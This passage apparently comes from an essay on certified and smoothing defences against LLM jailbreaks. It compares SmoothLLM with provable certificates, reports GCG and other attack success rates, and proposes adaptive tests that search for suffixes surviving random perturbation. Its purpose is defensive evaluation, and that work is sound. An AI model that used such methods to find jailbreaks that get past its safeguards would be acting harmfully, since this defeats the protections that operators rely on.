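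| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2 |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1 |
| 40% | 18 | 1 | 62.4 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9 |

The recommended setting is 70%, which cannot certify any edits. Settings that could certify three or more edits hide so much text that the model becomes much worse at answering questions.

The attack results don't depend on the theorem. At the 70% setting, the success rate of GCG fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and two other attacks succeeded in at most 1.5% of cases. The defence looks useful, but like the early results for SmoothLLM, these rates may not hold against a stronger attack.

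### The case for relying on a premise

A defender could reply that a proof for two tokens is barely relevant to the attacks chatbots face. The certified radius of 3.84 characters doesn't cover a 96-character suffix, while SmoothLLM stopped nearly all such suffixes in its first tests. SmoothLLM also protects the model's reply, which certificates that assume nothing about the model or the attack can't yet do at a useful level. It needs about ten runs of the model per prompt, compared with a million to compute one of Chen and colleagues' certificates.

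The number of queries an attack takes also favours the defender. Robey and colleagues estimate that finding one GCG suffix takes about 256,000 queries, and many attackers will copy a published one instead. For an operator who mainly expects copied attacks, a guarantee whose premise usually holds is probably more useful than a proof that covers only two tokens. Kumarappan and Mehrotra similarly recommend choosing ε according to the risk an organisation will accept.

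This is a good reason to use such a defence, but it doesn't make the defence's success rate a guarantee. A figure like 96.6% applies to particular attacks on a particular model, and an operator who reports it should name both.

The most informative test of the premise would be for attackers with full access to the system to search for prompts that still work on average after random changes. The results should include how often each prompt still works, because an average over 500 suffixes can hide the few that often survive. People should also read a sample of the replies, because matching them against a list of refusal phrases misclassifies nonsense.

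A further test would be to fix k and ε, then check whether they hold for attacks and models that appear later. If none of 500 new suffixes survived, the share of surviving suffixes from the same source would be below 0.92% with 99% confidence. A different kind of attack would need its own test, as the difference between GCG and PAIR shows.

Only a proof about the model itself, such as a Lipschitz bound, would cover attacks that nobody has tried.
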